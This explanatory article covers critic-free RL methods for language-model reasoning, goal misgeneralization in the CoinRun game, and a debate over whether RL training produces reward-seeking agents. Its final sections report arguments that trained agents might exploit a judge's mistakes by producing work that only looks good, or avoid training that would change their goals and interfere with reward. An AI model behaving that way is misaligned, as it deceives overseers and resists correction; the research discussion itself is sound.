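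The method needs this correction to outperform GRPO. A four-billion-parameter model scored 49.5% on a set of competition problems with the correction and 43.0% without it, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. Without the correction, the training reward also began to fall after about 150 steps. However, the correction loses some of the potential benefit of a value profile, because it still penalizes a good step in a failed solution, though less than a step where the estimate changed a lot.

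OPPO's lead over GRPO was greatest on long solutions. On one benchmark, OPPO scored 89.2% and GRPO 88.5% on solutions of up to 256 tokens, compared with 62.8% and 52.0% on solutions longer than 1,024 tokens. This fits the idea that equal credit becomes less useful as solutions grow. However, solution length depends on the model that wrote the solution, so each length group may contain different problems for the two methods.

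### The case for leaving out the critic

An ordinary critic is often as large as the model it evaluates, so it takes up a lot of memory, and it has to be trained alongside that model. The table shows how much such a critic helped in four of the papers. Scores are averages over mathematics benchmarks, and the papers use different sets of benchmarks and training problems.

| Paper and model size | PPO | GRPO | Paper's own method |
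|---|---|---|---|
| SP3O, 4 billion | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| SP3O, 8 billion | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| TPPO, 4 billion | 34.6% | 35.4% | 41.6% |
| TPPO, 8 billion | 37.5% | 38.5% | 45.9% |
| GenAC, 8 billion | 50.4% | 50.2% | 51.9% |
| SPPO, 1.5 billion | 44.1% | 47.1% | 48.1% |
| SPPO, 7 billion | 56.4% | 57.4% | 58.1% |

GRPO did better than PPO in five of the seven comparisons, and where PPO was ahead, it led by less than a point. In the smaller SPPO experiment, the model scored slightly lower after PPO training than the 45.0% it scored before. If a critic can't tell where a solution went wrong, its predictions within the solution add little but noise, so giving every token the same credit is reasonable.

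SPPO (sequence-level PPO) takes this argument further by treating the whole solution as a single action, as GRPO does in effect. Its critic makes one prediction per problem, and every token receives the reward minus this prediction. The critic can be much smaller than the actor. The seven-billion-parameter model scored 58.6% with a 1.5-billion-parameter critic, slightly more than with a full-sized critic.

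SPPO needs only one solution per problem, while GRPO needs a group to calculate its average. The paper reports that SPPO matched GRPO's best performance in about a sixth of the training time. On hard problems, every solution in a GRPO group can fail, and the model then learns nothing from them. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a group of eight solutions will all fail 92% of the time. With SPPO, each failure still produces a small update.

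SPPO's predictions had a correlation of only 0.64 with the measured success rates. They were too high for problems the model never solved, at around 0.5, and too low for those it always solved, at around 0.8. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, SPPO was only 1.0 and 0.5 points ahead of PPO, and TPPO beat SPPO by 6 to 8 points. A single prediction per problem is therefore a strong alternative to a poor critic and takes little compute, but a better critic may still be worth having.

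The need for a critic that can locate mistakes is likely to grow with the length of the task. Zhang describes agents that browse the web or write software over 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one software setup that averages 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an agent fails because of one wrong command on its third turn, GRPO penalizes dozens of sensible later actions as much as the mistake. Measuring values with continuations also becomes harder, because researchers have to restore the files, web pages and programs the agent was using as well as the text.

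## CoinRun: what the learned value function prefers when the coin moves

Critics that estimate the value of written solutions often give nearly flat estimates when something goes wrong. In the video game CoinRun, a critic's estimates rise and fall with what appears on the screen, and researchers have traced these changes to particular objects. Other researchers moved the game's only reward, a coin, to find out what an agent had learned to pursue. Its critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there, and its actor kept running past that point.

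*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents cope with new levels. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. The level ends when the character collects the coin, dies by touching an obstacle, or has used 1,000 steps. A program generates the levels, so there are always new ones to learn from, but the coin is always at the end.

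### Tracing value to objects on the screen

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on CoinRun with PPO for about two billion steps. Its network receives one small image at a time and has no memory. It calculates a value estimate and the probabilities of nine actions from each image.

Value is the probability of collecting the coin, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step. Even if success were certain, the value 51 steps from the coin would be only 0.95. A value of 0.95 therefore doesn't mean a 5% risk of dying. The agent failed only about one level in 200.

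Hilton and colleagues examined one of the network's middle layers to find out what the value estimates depended on. They raised all the activity in that layer from zero to its actual level in small steps and recorded how much each part of it changed the predicted value. These contributions add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the prediction with the layer set to zero. They grouped the parts into a few features and identified each feature by the image patches that activated it most. Some features responded to coins, others to saws or moving enemies. Coins usually raised the predicted value, and enemies usually lowered it.

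This helped explain the agent's failures. In one, an enemy passed in front of a saw while the character was in mid-air, and the saw came back into view too late for the character to avoid it. The network had no memory, so it could not account for a saw that had been visible a moment earlier.

Hilton and colleagues also looked for steps with unusually high or low advantage estimates. At one such step, the value jumped from 95% to 98% and back because the network responded to a yellow-brown shape in the background as if it were a coin. With discounting, that rise is equivalent to the coin being 31 steps closer. At another, the value fell from 94% to 85% because the network responded to the crouching character as if it were a saw. Neither error changed the agent's behaviour. Each lasted only one step, and an actor trained with PPO doesn't use the critic to choose actions, so a falsely high value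 can't directly draw it toward a state.

To test their interpretation, the researchers edited the network so that later layers no longer received a particular feature, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. Without the saw feature, the share of levels lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. Without the feature for enemies moving left, losses to those enemies rose from 0.16% to 4.69%. When the researchers made the saws invisible instead, the original agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the network without the saw feature must have had other ways to detect saws.

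The edits confirm that the agent uses these features. But the edited layer feeds both the value estimate and the choice of action, so the test can't show that the agent avoids saws because they lower the value. Both edits also removed hazards, so how much the agent relied on the coin is still unknown.

A smooth value profile may be a sign of memorisation. When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on only 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly toward the end of each level, much like the profile of the discounted corridor. They suspect the network had memorised how many steps were left, because its estimates depended on irrelevant background objects. Two such agents completed over 99.9% of their training levels but only 62% and 64% of new ones. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed about 99.3% of new ones.

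### Moving the coin

Hilton and colleagues point out that every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could produce that rise by adding 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or by adding 3 for the coin and subtracting 1 for the wall. The table also includes a critic that ignores the coin.

| Effect on value (coin, wall) | Both in view, as in training | Coin alone | Wall alone |
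|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| +3, −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0, +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

All three critics make the same prediction in training. Distinguishing them requires levels where the coin and the wall are in different places.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then tested it with the coin in a random place the character could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. The reward function was correct throughout, unlike the one that led the bicycle agent to ride in circles.

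It is hard to count how often the agent ignored the coin, because it hits many coins by accident on its way to the end. In a later test, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, since it ran past coins that were not in its way.

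Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably if just 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and their agent then handled coins placed anywhere. The amount of variety an agent needs in training depends on the task. In a maze where a mouse had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for the corner until they had spread the cheese over quite a large area.

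*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few training levels with randomly placed coins may not be enough to stop an agent from always running to the end. Suppose such an agent gets 59% of randomly placed coins, and 2% of training levels have them. Ignoring discounting, it misses only 0.02 × 0.41 ≈ 0.008 of a coin per level on average. If training stops when the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, the habit can survive. The paper proves that such a policy can count as nearly optimal in training and still pursue the wrong goal in use. The proof does not show how often this happens, and 2% was enough to greatly improve Langosco and colleagues' agents.

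Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. For an agent that ignores the coin, these are the levels where it misses the coin. In theory, a policy that nearly minimises the largest expected regret can't fall far short of the best return on any mix of the available levels. In grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training, although they still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal. The approach also needs levels that separate the two goals, and a correct reward in those levels.

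### An actor that runs past its critic's peak

Langosco and colleagues also compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. This matches the last row of the table, although maps of which pixels affected the estimates did not rule out a small role for the coin.

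In training, the character always collected the coin when it reached the wall, so the critic learned to use the wall as a predictor of success, and it was a good one. When the coin is elsewhere, the value function still has a local maximum at the wall, but reaching it earns no reward. The agent doesn't learn during the test, so no backup lowers this peak.

Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable to test whether the actor pursued whatever the critic valued. If it did, the agent should stop at the wall. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the value was highest just in front of it. They conclude that the critic had learned to value the wall while the actor had learned to move right.

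The actor learned to favour actions that worked better than its usual behaviour, which in training nearly always meant moving further right, while the critic learned to estimate how close the character was to success. No training run continued beyond the wall, so the actor never learned to stop there. The critic's lower values beyond the wall are also extrapolations to images that were not in its training data.

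*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) examines this difference in Procgen, a set of games that includes CoinRun. In many agents, the actor and critic share the layers that process images. Garcin and colleagues gave each its own layers. Compared with shared layers, the critic's layers held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's held 20% less. The actor's layers held 23% more information about which action led from one image to the next, and the critic's held 48% less.

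They illustrate this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent can choose an action just by recognising whether the current part is defective, but to estimate value it must also consider the parts still to come.

Separate layers can't explain the CoinRun result, because Langosco and colleagues' actor and critic shared layers and the actor's behavior still didn't match the critic's values. But the newer results make this mismatch less surprising. Garcin and colleagues also found that the critic influences which experiences the agent collects, because PPO uses the critic's predictions to update the actor. Some changes improved those predictions but prevented the actor from learning the best policy. A critic can therefore influence an actor during training and still predict poorly what the actor will do in a new situation.

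### Does training on reward produce an agent that seeks reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that training usually doesn't produce a "reward optimizer", which he defines as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. His argument mainly concerns methods such as PPO. If an agent gets a reward for putting trash in a can, training strengthens whatever led it to do so, such as recognising trash. Training need not strengthen any calculation about reward, because the agent may never have made one.

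Turner accepts that enough backups in every state would spread the value of a large reward to even the most distant states. But a real agent learns only from what it has tried. A drug on the other side of the world may be extremely rewarding, yet a person who has never taken it won't necessarily come to seek it.

Turner also answers the objection that training selects agents for high reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, then training selects just as strongly for agents that reach red objects. He does expect intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, but not primarily.

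In the comments on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that if an agent understands the world well, a policy of choosing the actions it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task, so training should tend to favour it. He added that limited exploration would not prevent this unless the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which he considers an extremely strong condition. For example, a human judge sometimes rewards work that only looks good, and an agent that reasons about the judge can gain from those mistakes.

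Steve Byrnes replied that the order of events matters. If reward and task completion coincide in the agent's early experience, it may come to want either one, or both. An agent that wants to complete the task and understands its own training may avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

Byrnes also stresses the value function's role in planning. An agent generally compares plans using its learned value function, because the reward comes only after it has acted. The value function may predict reward well in familiar situations, but a new plan can lead to situations where the function has never been tested. Reward can correct the estimate afterwards, but that may be too late if the plan was to interfere with the reward itself. The value function can also rate a plan too low relative to the reward it would bring. For example, people avoid addictive drugs that would be highly rewarding,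 because they judge taking them to be a bad plan.

### What CoinRun can and can't decide

Turner's argument correctly predicts that the CoinRun agent will pursue something that accompanied reward in training. But the coin, the wall and movement to the right all accompanied reward, and the argument doesn't predict which of them the agent will follow.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make such predictions. They trained 108 agents to find one or two coloured shapes in sequence in mazes, then had them choose between the objects in every possible pair. For each agent, they fitted a score to every object with the logistic formula that RLHF uses for human preferences. For 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. The agents' choices in new situations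 were therefore fairly consistent.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. But in an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young also found that agents were still drawn to features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. Their method predicts an agent's preferences from its whole training history by simulating how training would change a few numbers that determine its choices. These preferences come from behaviour, so they would not reveal a critic that disagreed with the actor.

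Christiano's argument predicts that training pushes agents to seek reward only where doing so earns more than the alternatives. In ordinary CoinRun training, running right earns as much as looking for the coin. With 2% of coins placed at random, looking for the coin earns more, and agents did learn to look for it. But Christiano was describing agents with a sophisticated understanding of the world. The CoinRun agents have no memory and choose each action from a single small image, so they are too simple to test whether training produces reasoning about reward.

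Byrnes's view predicts that a planning agent with Langosco and colleagues' critic would go to the wall and stay there, even if it could pass through. The agent in the experiment kept going, but PPO doesn't plan, so this is not evidence against his view. Researchers could test the prediction by combining the same critic with a search over possible moves.

In every version of the game, every coin gave a reward and nothing else did. An agent that looks for coins and one that looks for reward would therefore behave identically in all these levels. To tell them apart, researchers would need to take an agent that understands where its reward comes from and offer it a choice between a coin that gives no reward and a switch that does.
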